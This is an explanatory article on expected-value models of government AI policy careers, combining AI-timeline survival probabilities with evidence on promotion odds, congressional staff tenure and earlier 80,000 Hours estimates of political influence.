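# Expected-value models of government AI policy careers under uncertain AI timelines

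## The career decision and the parts of a model

An expected-value model of a government AI policy career estimates how much influence over AI a person can expect from working in government, given uncertainty about how fast they will advance and how soon AI will transform the world. Influence in government tends to come late in a career, so if AI transforms the world first, the years spent advancing may give them little influence over it. Most published models are short, informal calculations by career advisers and people who work in AI policy.

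A hypothetical 24-year-old American has just finished a master's degree and wants AI to turn out well. The Department of Commerce, which administers the US export controls on AI chips, has offered her a job as a junior analyst. A senator's office has offered her a job mostly answering constituents' letters. She could also join a think tank and work on AI from her first week. She thinks transformative AI is about as likely to come in the next ten years as later, but she isn't very confident in that estimate.

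The advice she will find is mixed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, recommends US government work on AI to people who suit it. Yet its article *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. An older article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), describes the difficulty of being in an influential post at the moment when AI has advanced far enough for the key decisions to come up. She needs numbers to weigh that difficulty against the attractions of the job.

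### Timelines and probabilities

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world so much that it badly disrupts plans made beforehand. The definition follows Toby Ord, who argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that this threshold matters most for career planning. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters use different thresholds, such as AI that can replace nearly all remote workers, so readers need to know which threshold a forecast uses to interpret its date.

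The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A career with a one-in-ten chance of producing 50 units of influence and a nine-in-ten chance of producing none has an expected value of 5 units, although no such career would actually produce 5. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who enters AI policy work to have little impact, and recommends the work because of the rare large successes.

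A timeline distribution is the probability a person gives to each possible arrival year of transformative AI. Suppose the graduate has the following invented distribution, with each period's probability spread evenly across its years.

| Years from now | Chance that AI arrives in this period | Chance that AI has not arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20% | 80% |
| 6–10 | 30% | 50% |
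| 11–20 | 30% | 20% |
| After 20 | 20% | – |

Her median is year 10, because she gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then. The tails are the very early and very late ends of the distribution, and her late tail is the 20% she puts beyond year 20. The last column shows the survival probability S(t), the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t. Her S(5) is 80%.

The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. She assigns three percentage points to each year from 11 to 20. At the start of year 11, 50 points remain, so the hazard rate that year is 3 out of 50, or 6%. By year 20 only 23 points remain, so the hazard rate is 13%. The hazard rate therefore rises with each year that passes without AI, even though she assigns the same number of points to each year. This is easy to miss when one looks only at the first column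 of percentages.

Ord objects that medians hide nearly all of this. His example is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who as of March 2026 had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Someone told only that the median is four years away would probably picture a range of three to five years.

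### The ranks

The executive branch of the US federal government employs about two million civilians. Most of the white-collar ones work on the General Schedule, a ladder of 15 grades from GS-1 to GS-15 administered by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). According to OPM's *General Schedule*, a bachelor's degree typically qualifies a newcomer for GS-5 and a master's degree for GS-9, so the graduate would probably start at GS-9. Promotion generally takes at least a year. Each job advertisement also lists the highest grade for the post, and an employee has to compete for any promotion beyond it.

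The Senior Executive Service (SES) ranks above GS-15. Its members manage major programs and often report directly to an agency's Senate-confirmed leaders. It had 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026), or about one for every 300 civilian employees. Most are career officials who won their posts in a merit competition. The number of career members fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, according to *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. This decline could help or hurt someone starting now, because departures open vacancies but agencies may not fill them with career staff.

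Political appointees enter government outside the civil service career track. A president can make about 4,000 such appointments, and most appointees leave by the end of the administration. More than 1,300 of the posts, including those of Cabinet secretaries, require Senate confirmation, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Political Appointee Tracker*. The rest include a minority of SES posts and the Schedule C posts, which range from junior assistant to chief of staff. 80,000 Hours considers appointees' roles more influential on the whole than civil servants' roles, because appointees set direction and civil servants carry it out, but appointments nearly always go to people from the president's party.

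Political appointees don't have to work their way up the General Schedule first. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* (2026) reports that, under each of the last three administrations, roughly 70% of the appointees who took posts that don't require Senate confirmation in the first 18 months had never worked for the federal government. Of those who joined the second Trump administration in its first 18 months, nearly a quarter had left by the end of that period. A model that includes the chance of reaching such a post but omits the chance of losing it will overstate the value of this route.

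The distinction between career and political jobs has also changed. In June 2026 President Trump placed about 8,000 policy-related career positions in a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which has different dismissal rules from most of the civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026) also describes a new Schedule G, for policy staff who come and go with a president. Career records from before these changes may not reliably predict a mid-career policy official's future job security.

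Congress has its own ladder, and a shorter one. Personal staff work for a single member and handle everything that member's office deals with, from letters to legislation. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and do more of the actual drafting of bills, which makes their jobs more influential and harder to get. The Senate Employment Office publishes the experience that Senate offices typically prefer:

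- up to about two years for the staff who sort and answer constituents' letters
- two to four years or more for those who manage a small policy portfolio
- three to five years or more for those who manage a full one, or who do professional policy work for a committee
- eight to ten years for the person who directs a committee's majority or minority staff

These are preferences that each office sets for itself. Strong performers can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025). Titles are a rough guide to influence because duties differ between offices, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* notes. A single election can also move a whole committee staff from the majority to the minority.

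The nearest British equivalents are the Senior Civil Service, which had 7,525 members in 2025 (Institute for Government, *Civil service grades*), and ministers' political aides, known as special advisers (Institute for Government, *Special advisers*).

### The model in words

A model needs a common unit to add up the influence of all these jobs over a career. Rank value is the influence on AI outcomes that a year in a given rank brings, with an entry-level year set to 1. If a senior post has a rank value of 10, one year in it counts as much as ten entry-level years.

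Rank value should measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens and what would have happened if someone else had held the job. A powerful official adds very little if their replacement would have made the same decisions. Rank value can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance, partly because bad government policies are hard to reverse.

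The model calculates a career's expected value in that unit by adding up its expected value in each future year. For each year, it multiplies the chance of holding each rank by the value of that rank, adds the results for all the ranks, and multiplies the total by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

Ord makes the same calculation for a single project. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have without an AI deadline. A career produces value year by year, so each year needs its own discount. The discount is small for the first few years and larger for the later ones, which are also when a senior post becomes likely.

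The model in this form treats work before AI arrives as fully valuable and work afterward as worthless. This is more extreme than Ord's position that plans maturing after AI arrives are likely to be seriously disrupted. The model also counts a year of influence in 2027 the same as one in 2035, though the important decisions about AI may cluster in one period or the other.

To decide whether to take the government career, the graduate has to compare its total with the total for her alternative, calculated in the same units and with the same timeline distribution. Thirty entry-level years' worth of influence in government is a good result if the think tank would bring her 15, but not if it would bring her 60. Her alternative could also be a policy job at an AI company, which 80,000 Hours in its older article preferred to a similarly senior post in Washington as a place to begin.

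Beliefs about AI timelines can change which job is better only if one pays off earlier than the other. If the think tank job would bring exactly twice the influence of the government job in every year, it wins under any timeline distribution, because AI arriving early cuts both totals by the same proportion. Ord guesses, without giving a calculation, that when a person's best option needs five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that the best option is often several times better than the runner-up.

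### Why a late promotion can still count

Even if the graduate's median for transformative AI is year 10 and she would reach a senior rank in year 12, it doesn't follow that she should reject the career.

Her own distribution gives a 44% chance that AI has not arrived by the end of year 12. Suppose she has a 25% chance of holding a senior post by then, and that the post has a rank value of 10. The senior post alone adds 0.44 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.1 to her total for year 12. Her first year in government adds 0.96, because AI has almost certainly not arrived and she is certain to be at entry level. Year 12, which she was ready to write off, is therefore worth slightly more than her first year, and there are further senior years after it.

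The inference would hold for someone with the same median, year 10, but a different distribution. If she were certain that AI would come by the end of year 11, S(12) would be zero and so would the value of a promotion in year 12. The two distributions differ in how the probability after year 10 is spread over later years, which the median does not determine.

"Senior rank in year 12" is a point estimate too. She might get there in year 7, through a committee staff job or a political appointment, or she might never get there. The argument also gives no weight to her first 11 years, although 80,000 Hours thinks even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to the experts around them.

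This does not show that the Commerce job is the right choice. With a rank value of 3 instead of 10, the senior post's contribution in year 12 would fall to 0.33, and the think tank might then have the higher expected value.

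## Early estimates of political influence that left timelines out

The graduate's 25% chance of a senior post and its rank value of 10 are made-up numbers. Between 2012 and 2019, 80,000 Hours published four attempts to estimate such numbers from evidence, two for British politics and two for American government. Some of the facts behind these estimates have since changed, but they include most of their arithmetic, so readers can check each factor and see which ones affect the result most.

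### The odds of reaching Parliament

In 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012), Carl Shulman estimated a politically ambitious student's chances using reference-class forecasting, in which a person takes the success rate of a group they belong to as an estimate of their own chance. A narrower group usually resembles the person more closely but has fewer members to count.

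Shulman first estimated a random Briton's chance of ever serving in the House of Commons. About 62 million people lived in the UK, and he estimated that at least 3,100 of them were, had been or would become members, so the chance was about 1 in 20,000.

The next estimate was for Oxford graduates. At odds of 1 in 20,000, the roughly 750,000 people born in a typical year would include about 37 future MPs. Oxford graduates made up 102 of the 608 MPs with known educational backgrounds, or 17%, so about six of the 37 would come from Oxford. The university awarded about 3,100 undergraduate degrees a year, which puts an Oxford graduate's chance at about 1 in 500. The degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE) took in just under 8% of Oxford's undergraduates but had produced about a third of its MPs, so Shulman put a PPE graduate's chance at 1 in 125.

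Many PPE graduates never run for office. To estimate the odds for people who try, Shulman looked up 22 former presidents of Oxford's student government and of the Oxford Union, its debating society, starting with those of 1974. Ten had pursued politics in some form, and four of these had reached the Commons. He could not trace four others and assumed that half of them had tried and failed. Four successes among 12 people who tried matches his figure of "perhaps 1 in 3", though he does not show the calculation.

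With only 12 people, a standard 95% confidence interval for four successes runs from about 10% to 65%. The success rate also depends on what counts as trying. Shulman's ten include a man who rose through the local civil service and another who inherited a title. His notes identify only six of the 22 as candidates for the Commons, so the four successes are 67% of known candidates but 18% of the whole group. A web search is also more likely to miss a failed candidate than an MP, which makes the odds look better than they were.

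Shulman guessed that a former student president who was already an MP had as much as a 1 in 100 chance of becoming Prime Minister. Multiplying by 1 in 3 gives 1 in 300, and he put the range at 1 in 300 to 1 in 500. He based this partly on Britain having had 21 Prime Ministers since 1901, or about one every five years. Turnover has since sped up. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, was the seventh in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). If that pace continued, the chance of ever becoming Prime Minister would be nearly four times as high, but each one would serve for about a quarter as long, so the expected number of years in office would be the same. An expected-value model depends on those expected years, which can't be calculated from the chance of ever holding the post alone.

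The Oxford advantage may also have shrunk. In Shulman's data, 26% of MPs had been to Oxford or Cambridge. The Sutton Trust's *Parliamentary Privilege* (2024) puts the share at 20% after the 2024 election. If Oxford's own share fell in proportion, an Oxford graduate's chance would now be about 1 in 650 rather than 1 in 500.

### A politician's influence in pounds

In February 2014, Paul Christiano added an estimate of influence to these odds in 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*. He measured influence as the government spending that a capable, motivated PPE graduate could expect to direct by trying for office. He assumed that politicians share influence roughly equally. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning about influence in politics* (2014) defends that assumption by arguing that if 100 politicians have one vote each, each has about 1% of their combined impact.

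Christiano's main calculation is:

£720 billion × 1/300 × 1/16 = £150 million

Two further reductions bring the total to between £7.5 million and £75 million. The 1/300 and the 1/16 each combine two smaller factors.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Counts of graduates in office, plus a judgement about how to weight MPs and ministers |
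| One committed student's share of the influence of a year's PPE graduates | 1/50 | Class size, plus conversations with students |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence over policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Policy's share of influence over spending | 1/2 | Judgement |
| Public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
| Reduction for coordination | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Reduction for specificity | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

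The 1/6 factor has the best support. PPE graduates were about 5% of MPs and 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet, and Christiano chose a figure in between. If backbench MPs held all the influence, the factor would be 1/20. The 1/50 factor is less certain. About 200 British students took PPE each year, and students told Christiano that between a fifth and a third of them were committed to a political career, so 40 to 67 people would share the year's influence.

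Christiano reached the 1/16 by halving four times. He gave half of all influence to voters, half of the remainder to people outside party politics, such as civil servants and regulators, and half of what was left to people in party politics who were not on an MP's career track. He then halved the result again because officials have leeway in how they spend the money. He found no academic consensus on any of this, and drew on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. If the fraction kept at each step were two-thirds instead of a half, the £150 million would become £474 million. If it were one-third, it would become £30 million. These two estimates differ by a factor of 16, and neither fraction looks less reasonable than a half.

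The reduction for coordination applies to politicians with unusual aims, who have to bargain with colleagues now and with successors later. Christiano halved their influence for each, but took nothing off for politicians whose aims are widely shared. The reduction for specificity applies because much political influence works through precedent and changing norms, which are hard to direct toward a particular goal. Someone who wants a larger welfare state might keep half of their influence, while someone seeking government funding for a particular organisation might keep a fifth. A politician with a narrow, unusual aim ends up with 1/4 × 1/5, or 1/20, of the original £150 million.

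The £7.5 million figure still overstates the good done, because the government would have spent the money on something anyway. Christiano thought this correction was often small. If the new use is three times as valuable as the old one, the correction reduces the apparent gain by a third. The correction would be much larger for someone who thinks the government already spends its money well.

He put the margin of error at a factor of ten or more. He called his inputs conservative but also expected further research to lower the estimate, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. The result also depends heavily on the person. The same method gives about £94,000 to £940,000 for a random Oxford or Cambridge graduate, and he guessed that the figure would be at least ten times higher for a graduate who intended to enter politics.

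### The odds of reaching Congress

80,000 Hours published the American version, *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?*, in 2015. Congress had 535 voting members and the country had 320 million people, so about 1 in 600,000 Americans was a member at any time.

Former congressional staff have far better odds of winning a seat in Congress. About 15,000 politically oriented staff worked in Congress. Assuming each stayed for five years, there were about 100,000 current and former staff aged 40 to 75. Of these, 102 were members of Congress, or about 1 in 1,000. Members served for 12 years on average, so the seats would turn over about three times during those 35 years, which raises the chance of ever winning one to about 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours guessed that one staffer in eight wanted to be a member, which raises the chance for those who did to roughly 1 in 40.

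The calculation for Harvard Law School works the same way. Its 18 alumni in Congress came from about 20,000 graduates in the same age range, which gives each graduate about a 1 in 375 chance of ever serving. Contacts at the school estimated that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 students would seriously consider running, which puts those students' chances between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12. The figures for three other law schools, including Yale's, were within a factor of two.

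In both cases the counts give a fairly modest chance, which the method then divides by an estimate of the share of people who want the job. If one staffer in four wants a seat, the odds are about 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 40. If only one in 16 does, they are about 1 in 20. The method also assumes that nobody outside the ambitious group ever wins. A law student with no interest in Congress at 25 may run and win at 45, and every such case makes the estimated odds too high for the students who were ambitious from the start.

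The odds also do not measure how much a job in Congress helps. Staff gain experience and contacts there, but many were obsessed with politics before they arrived, and 80,000 Hours could not separate the two effects. Accepting the senator's offer would therefore not raise the graduate's chance from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 40.

80,000 Hours estimated the value of a seat in Congress by dividing a federal budget of $4 trillion by 535, which gives about $7.5 billion per member per year. It supposed that members could redirect 10% of this, or $750 million, so a 1 in 100 chance of that power is worth $7.5 million. That figure is for each year in office, whereas Christiano's £150 million covers a whole career. An average 12-year tenure would bring the American total to $90 million. The 10% serves the same purpose as Christiano's 1/16 and is no better supported. The American estimate also omits his reductions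 for coordination and specificity, which would cut the $7.5 million to between $375,000 and $3.75 million.

In another respect, the estimate is too low for an expected-value model because it gives no value to the years before the election. 80,000 Hours pointed out that law and congressional work are decent careers even for people who never win a seat. Its more recent *US electoral politics* is also optimistic about running for office, partly because many offices attract little or no competition.

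### Budget per official

Only one of the four estimates concerns AI. It first appeared in Bowerman's *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019). 80,000 Hours based the article on conversations with people including three senior government officials, three federal employees in science and technology, and three congressional staffers. In 2023, it revised the article and retitled it *Working in US AI policy*.

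The revised version uses budget per official as a rough proxy for influence. 80,000 Hours divides the discretionary budget, the part of federal spending that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at or above various levels of seniority. The article gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the published results don't follow from that figure.

| Group | Number of people | Published figure per person | With $1.2 trillion | With $1.7 trillion |
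|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million | $425 million |

A footnote gives a newer budget of $1.7 trillion for 2022, and the published figures match it. 80,000 Hours probably updated the table in 2023 and left the old number in the text.

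The error does not affect the comparison between ranks. A political appointee's figure is about 600 times the average employee's whatever the budget, because there are about 600 employees for every appointee. The proxy only divides the budget by headcount, so it can change even if nobody's authority does. If the number of career SES members falls from about 8,000 to 5,837, as it had by January 2026, the budget for each member of the senior group rises from $142 million to about $173 million.

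The method also counts the same money several times, because it credits an analyst, the SES member who runs the program and the appointee above them each with a share of the whole budget, as if the other two had no influence over it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and describes the figures as more of an upper bound on average influence. It also guesses that the figures greatly overstate the influence of junior staff and understate that of senior staff.

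Suppose instead that appointees control half of the $1.7 trillion, 8,000 career SES members control a quarter and everyone else controls the rest. This removes the double counting and cuts an appointee's share from $425 million to about $213 million. An ordinary employee's share falls proportionally more, from about $740,000 to $186,000, so the appointee now has over 1,100 times as much. The split is invented, but it shows why the dollar figures are a poor basis for valuing ranks. Better evidence would have to show who actually changes decisions.

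Budgets are a particularly awkward measure of influence in AI policy. A Commerce Department analyst who helps write an export control may affect a whole country's chip supply without spending much public money. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about negotiating agreements to prevent a race to the bottom on AI safety.

### The chance of a senior federal post

The same article estimates that a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6% of their career in the SES. The estimate comes from a model that the article calls very simplistic and that assumes only Washington employees reach the SES. The article gives no derivation in its text or footnotes.

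If all employees have equal chances and the workforce stays the same size, the share of a career that an employee can expect to spend in the SES equals the SES's share of the workforce. OPM's *Federal Civilian Employment* lists 141,367 permanent full-time employees in the District of Columbia in September 2017. The SES then had about 8,000 members, or 5.7% of that number, which may be where the 6% came from. But the article's own table lists 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which would give only about 2%.

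The lower answer is probably closer. About three in ten career SES members work outside the Washington area, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service Trends Over 25 Years*. The remaining 5,600 or so are 2% of the 282,666 employees that OPM counted in the metropolitan area. Even the narrow method now gives less than 6%. Leubsdorf and Wilson (2025), in *Current Federal Civilian Employment by State and Congressional District*, report 162,489 employees in the District in September 2024. The Partnership for Public Service reports about 6,600 SES members in January 2026, or about 4% of that number.

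As 80,000 Hours notes, the chance of ever reaching the SES must be higher than the average 6% of a career spent there, because nobody spends a whole career in the SES. If promotion comes after 22 years of a 30-year career, an average of 6% implies that more than one in five Washington employees eventually reach the SES, and an average of 2% implies about one in 13.

Personnel records suggest that even this is generous for federal employees as a whole. *Chapter 4 Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA)*, part of a 2018 student thesis, followed 27,932 career employees across the country and found that 482 of them, or 1.7%, reached the SES. The sample favoured a high rate, because it included only people who had served for at least 15 years and excluded anyone on the General Schedule who was below GS-9 in their tenth year (*Chapter 2 Data*). On the other hand, the count misses any later promotions,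 since the records end in 2011, and the few people who reached the SES in under ten years.

80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average, and reported a common belief in Washington that graduates of top law schools rise further. The thesis does not identify schools, but 4.8% of employees with professional degrees, which include law degrees, reached the SES, compared with 1.4% of those with only a bachelor's degree.

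80,000 Hours then uses a different number, an assumed 10% chance that a typical entrant reaches a senior role. It wants at least 20 senior officials who understand advanced AI, because it expects at least that many senior offices to be involved, and this would take 200 entrants at 10%. In the thesis, 4.8% of people at GS-14 in their tenth year went on to reach the SES, as did 15.7% of those at GS-15, so 10% would fit someone who had already climbed most of the General Schedule. "Senior role" is broader than the SES, and political appointments could account for some of the difference. The same target would need 400 entrants at 5% and 1,000 at 2%.

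### When the influence arrives

None of these calculations includes the year in which a person gains influence. Leaving it out was reasonable for the first three, which were meant to compare politics with careers such as finance and did not involve an AI deadline, but it is a serious omission for someone with the graduate's timeline distribution.

Shulman's own sample includes the dates his estimate left out. Matthew Taylor entered the Commons two years after leading Oxford's student government, and John Grogan entered 15 years after leading it. Each counts as one success out of 12. The graduate's distribution gives a 92% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of year 2, but only a 35% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of year 15. A first year in office that came as late as Grogan's would therefore be worth less than 40% as much to her as one that came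 as early as Taylor's.

The estimate for Congress covers people aged 40 to 75. The graduate is 24, so she will reach that age range in 16 years, when her survival probability will be 32%. A first year in office worth $7.5 million without an AI deadline would be worth $2.4 million, and later years would be worth less.

Christiano matched one year of government spending to one year's PPE graduates. Over any long period, he reasoned, total influence and the number of graduates both grow in proportion to the number of years, so the influence per graduate does not depend on the dates. This works if government carries on indefinitely in much the same way. If it does not, the older cohorts already in office use up the influence while the new one is still waiting. If a PPE graduate gains influence only after 20 years, and the graduate's distribution gives a 20% chance that AI has not arrived by then,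 the £150 million shrinks to £30 million at most.

80,000 Hours warned about timing in its AI article but did not include it in the calculation. If its 200 entrants took 20 years to produce 20 senior officials, the graduate's distribution would give a one-in-five chance that those officials were in place before transformative AI, so the expected number in time would be four. If they took ten years, the expected number would be ten. The 10% chance of seniority is the same in both cases, so a model has to replace it with a separate chance of reaching seniority in each year.

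## The chance of reaching an influential rank by a given year

Officials influence decisions only while they hold their posts, so the model needs the chance that the graduate holds each rank in each year. That can be far lower than the chance that she has reached it by then. If she becomes a committee's staff director in year 9 and leaves at the end of year 10, she will still count as having reached a senior rank in every later year, but she will have had senior-level influence only in years 9 and 10.

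The chance of holding a rank depends on how long people take to reach it and how long they stay. Congressional payroll records are good evidence on how long people stay. The evidence for the executive branch is better on the time taken to reach a rank than on the time spent in it.

### How long congressional staff stay in a job

*Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016* (Petersen and Eckman, 2016) used House payroll records to calculate how long staff had been in their current jobs on March 31 of each year. The Congressional Research Service did the same for Senate committees. The figures below are 11-year averages for some of the jobs that matter to a policy career.

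| Job | Average years in the job so far | Median | Under 1 year | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House staff assistant | 1.7 | 0.9 | 52% | 9% |
| House legislative correspondent | 1.1 | 0.8 | 61% | 2% |
| House legislative assistant | 1.7 | 1.2 | 41% | 5% |
| House legislative director | 2.3 | 1.7 | 34% | 12% |
| House chief of staff | 3.7 | 2.8 | 22% | 30% |
| Senate committee professional staff | 3.5 | 2.3 | 25% | 28% |
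| Senate committee staff director | 2.7 | 1.5 | 30% | 19% |
| Senate committee minority staff director | 1.3 | 1.2 | 45% | 2% |

The figures understate how long people stay, because everyone counted was still in the job and would serve longer. They also overstate it, because a person who stays for ten years is much more likely to be on the payroll on a given March 31 than one who stays for three months. These two effects cancel out if the chance of leaving is the same every year, however long someone has been there. The average time served so far then equals m, the average length of a new hire's whole stay, and the share of staff who have served at least t years is e^(−t/m).

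The formula fits legislative directors well. They run the policy work in a member's office. With m at 2.3, the formula predicts that 35% are in their first year and 11% have served five years or more, and the actual shares were 34% and 12%. This implies that about 35% of them leave the job each year, either for a better one or to get out of Congress. The formula fits staff assistants less well because a few of them stay for a very long time.

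Suppose a new hire works as a staff assistant, legislative correspondent and legislative assistant, in that order, before becoming legislative director. The first three jobs together take 4.5 years on average. If the chance of moving on from each job stays constant over time, the median time to legislative director is 4.0 years, one person in ten gets there within about 1.6 years, and one in ten needs more than eight. The three medians in the table add up to only 2.9 years, which is too low because the median of a total generally isn't the sum of the medians.

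| | End of year 5 | End of year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever become legislative director | 65% | 96% |
| Is legislative director now | 30% | 12% |

By year 10, almost everyone in this calculation has been a legislative director, but only about one in eight still is. Some of the others will have become chiefs of staff or joined a committee, and a model should count them at those ranks.

The calculation overstates the odds because it assumes that everyone who leaves a job is promoted, and the payroll data don't track where people go. If only half of the departures from each job were promotions, one new hire in eight would ever become a legislative director, and about 4% would hold the job at the end of year 5. The timing is more plausible than the odds, since it roughly matches the three to five years of experience that Senate offices prefer for a full policy portfolio. The data are ten years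 old, although the U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) found a similar average of 2.5 years in the job among 3,788 staff in members' offices.

### How long the federal ladder takes

The graduate would start at the Commerce Department at GS-9. Policy analysts usually move from GS-9 to GS-11 and then up one grade at a time, so she would need five promotions to reach GS-15. Until recently, a time-in-grade rule required 52 weeks at each grade before a promotion, so reaching GS-15 would have taken at least five years.

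The time-in-grade rule dated from the Korean War, when Congress wanted to stop wartime agencies from promoting people too quickly, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Elimination of Time-in-Grade* (2026). OPM proposed abolishing the rule in the 1990s and again in 2008, when it issued a final rule but withdrew it before it took effect. OPM published a new final rule on October 19, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

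The five-year minimum will probably still apply to most people. Candidates must still meet OPM's qualification standards, which usually require a year of experience at a level equivalent to the next lower grade. Someone who did more demanding work before joining, or who takes on duties above her grade, may now be able to use that experience to qualify for promotion sooner. Tarquinii (2026), a former federal personnel chief, argues in the commentary *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers need to watch who gets the assignments that make people competitive for promotion. OPM doesn't expect many very rapid promotions. It cites an experiment at China Lake that replaced the usual grades with broad pay bands, where staff at first progressed more slowly than people on the General Schedule.

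The rule was never the main reason senior officials are old. The average SES member in 1996 was 51.9 years old and had served for 22.8 years, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *The Fact Book* (1997), so they had joined the government at about 29. These averages describe people already in the SES, so they overstate the wait to get in. If the average member had been in the SES for six years, which is a guess, they were promoted after about 17 years of service.

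More recent age figures suggest that the wait has not shortened. In 1998, about 30% of career SES members were under 50. In 2022, according to the Partnership for Public Service, 26.6% were above 60 and a majority were in their 50s, which leaves fewer than a quarter under 50.

The graduate will turn 40 in 16 years, and very few people reach the SES before that age. About 4% of SES members were under 40 in 2015, and most of those were political appointees, according to Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015). Career officials under 40 therefore made up less than 2% of the SES. The service had roughly 7,800 members in 2018, of whom 650 were non-career, according to the Office of Personnel Management. If it was about the same size in 2015, fewer than 160 career members were under 40.

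The SES has made up about 0.4% of the federal workforce for 25 years, as Government Executive's *The Senior Executive Service is becoming less white and male* (2023) reports. In Britain, the 7,525 members of the Senior Civil Service made up about 1.4% of roughly 550,000 civil servants in 2025. But the British service starts at deputy director, so it probably includes some jobs that would be GS-15 in Washington. Neither percentage measures how long it takes to reach senior rank, and a British official's better odds may be due as much to where the senior service starts as to faster promotion.

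### Getting the first job

All of these figures describe people who got in. The graduate has two offers, but many people with her degree will have none, and a model that assumes they all start in an entry-level position will overstate their expected influence.

The federal government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, and its target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. Saving three weeks makes almost no difference to a career. A security clearance, which most White House jobs require, can matter more because it can take from a few months to over a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

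Competition matters much more than paperwork. White House posts are among the hardest to get, and few people start their policy careers there. Fellowships can bypass much of the usual hiring process, and 80,000 Hours recommends programs such as Horizon and TechCongress to people who expect the key AI decisions within three to five years. Many fellowships require an advanced degree. 80,000 Hours still mentions the Presidential Management Fellowship, a traditional route into government for people with new graduate degrees, but President Trump ordered its end in February 2025.

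A standard job-search model can show whether trying to get in is worth the cost. Imagine that the graduate has a friend with no offers who wants to give up other work and apply for AI policy jobs full time. The model needs five inputs:

- the runway, or how long the friend can afford to search (nine months)
- the burn rate, or what the search costs in living expenses and lost pay ($40,000 a year)
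- the number of suitable openings (24 a year)
- the chance that each application succeeds (5%)
- the value of getting a job, compared with going back to the old one ($100,000)

All of these numbers are invented. The value can include both money and impact if the friend can put a price on the impact.

The chance of finding a job before the money runs out is 1 − e^(−24 × 0.05 × 0.75), or 59%. If each application has a 2% chance of success instead of 5%, the chance of finding a job in time drops to 30%.

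A search breaks even when the expected gain from a year of applications equals the burn rate. The break-even chance per application is therefore:

$40,000 ÷ (24 × $100,000) = 1.7%

At 2% the search is still worth trying, even though it will fail 70% of the time. The length of the runway changes how much the friend stands to gain or lose, but not the break-even chance. AI timelines affect the break-even chance because they change the value of the job. If transformative AI is likely to arrive early enough to halve that value, the break-even chance doubles to 3.3%, and a search at 2% is no longer worthwhile.

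The 59% is probably too optimistic, because applications are not independent. Whatever puts off one employer may well put off the next. Suppose the friend is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 10% chance at each opening, or a weak one, with no chance. The average chance per opening is still 5%, but the chance of finding a job falls to 42%. After 15 rejections, the friend should think it more likely that the next 15 applications will fail too.

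The $100,000 figure is also hard to estimate. It should reflect counterfactual impact, which is probably small for a popular fellowship with hundreds of capable applicants and larger for a job that needs an unusual mix of skills.

### Shortcuts

People have often reached senior federal grades fastest by starting their careers outside government. Even the old time-in-grade rule did not apply to people who applied through an open competition, or to staff in the excepted service, the part of the civil service outside the normal competitive hiring rules. Someone with several years' relevant work at a think tank or an AI company could therefore apply directly for a GS-14 post. 80,000 Hours considers the civil service a good option for people who already have substantial experience elsewhere.

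This shortcut may not save much time on the way to the middle ranks. The fastest climb from GS-9 to GS-14 takes four years, and a think tank analyst might need as long to qualify. The shortcut saves more time when compared with a typical climb, and the analyst can also work on AI in the meantime. A federal employee who wrote to 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* in early 2025 had spent almost four years on AI governance, was not in a leadership position and doubted that the job was having much effect. The adviser thought staying could still be worthwhile.

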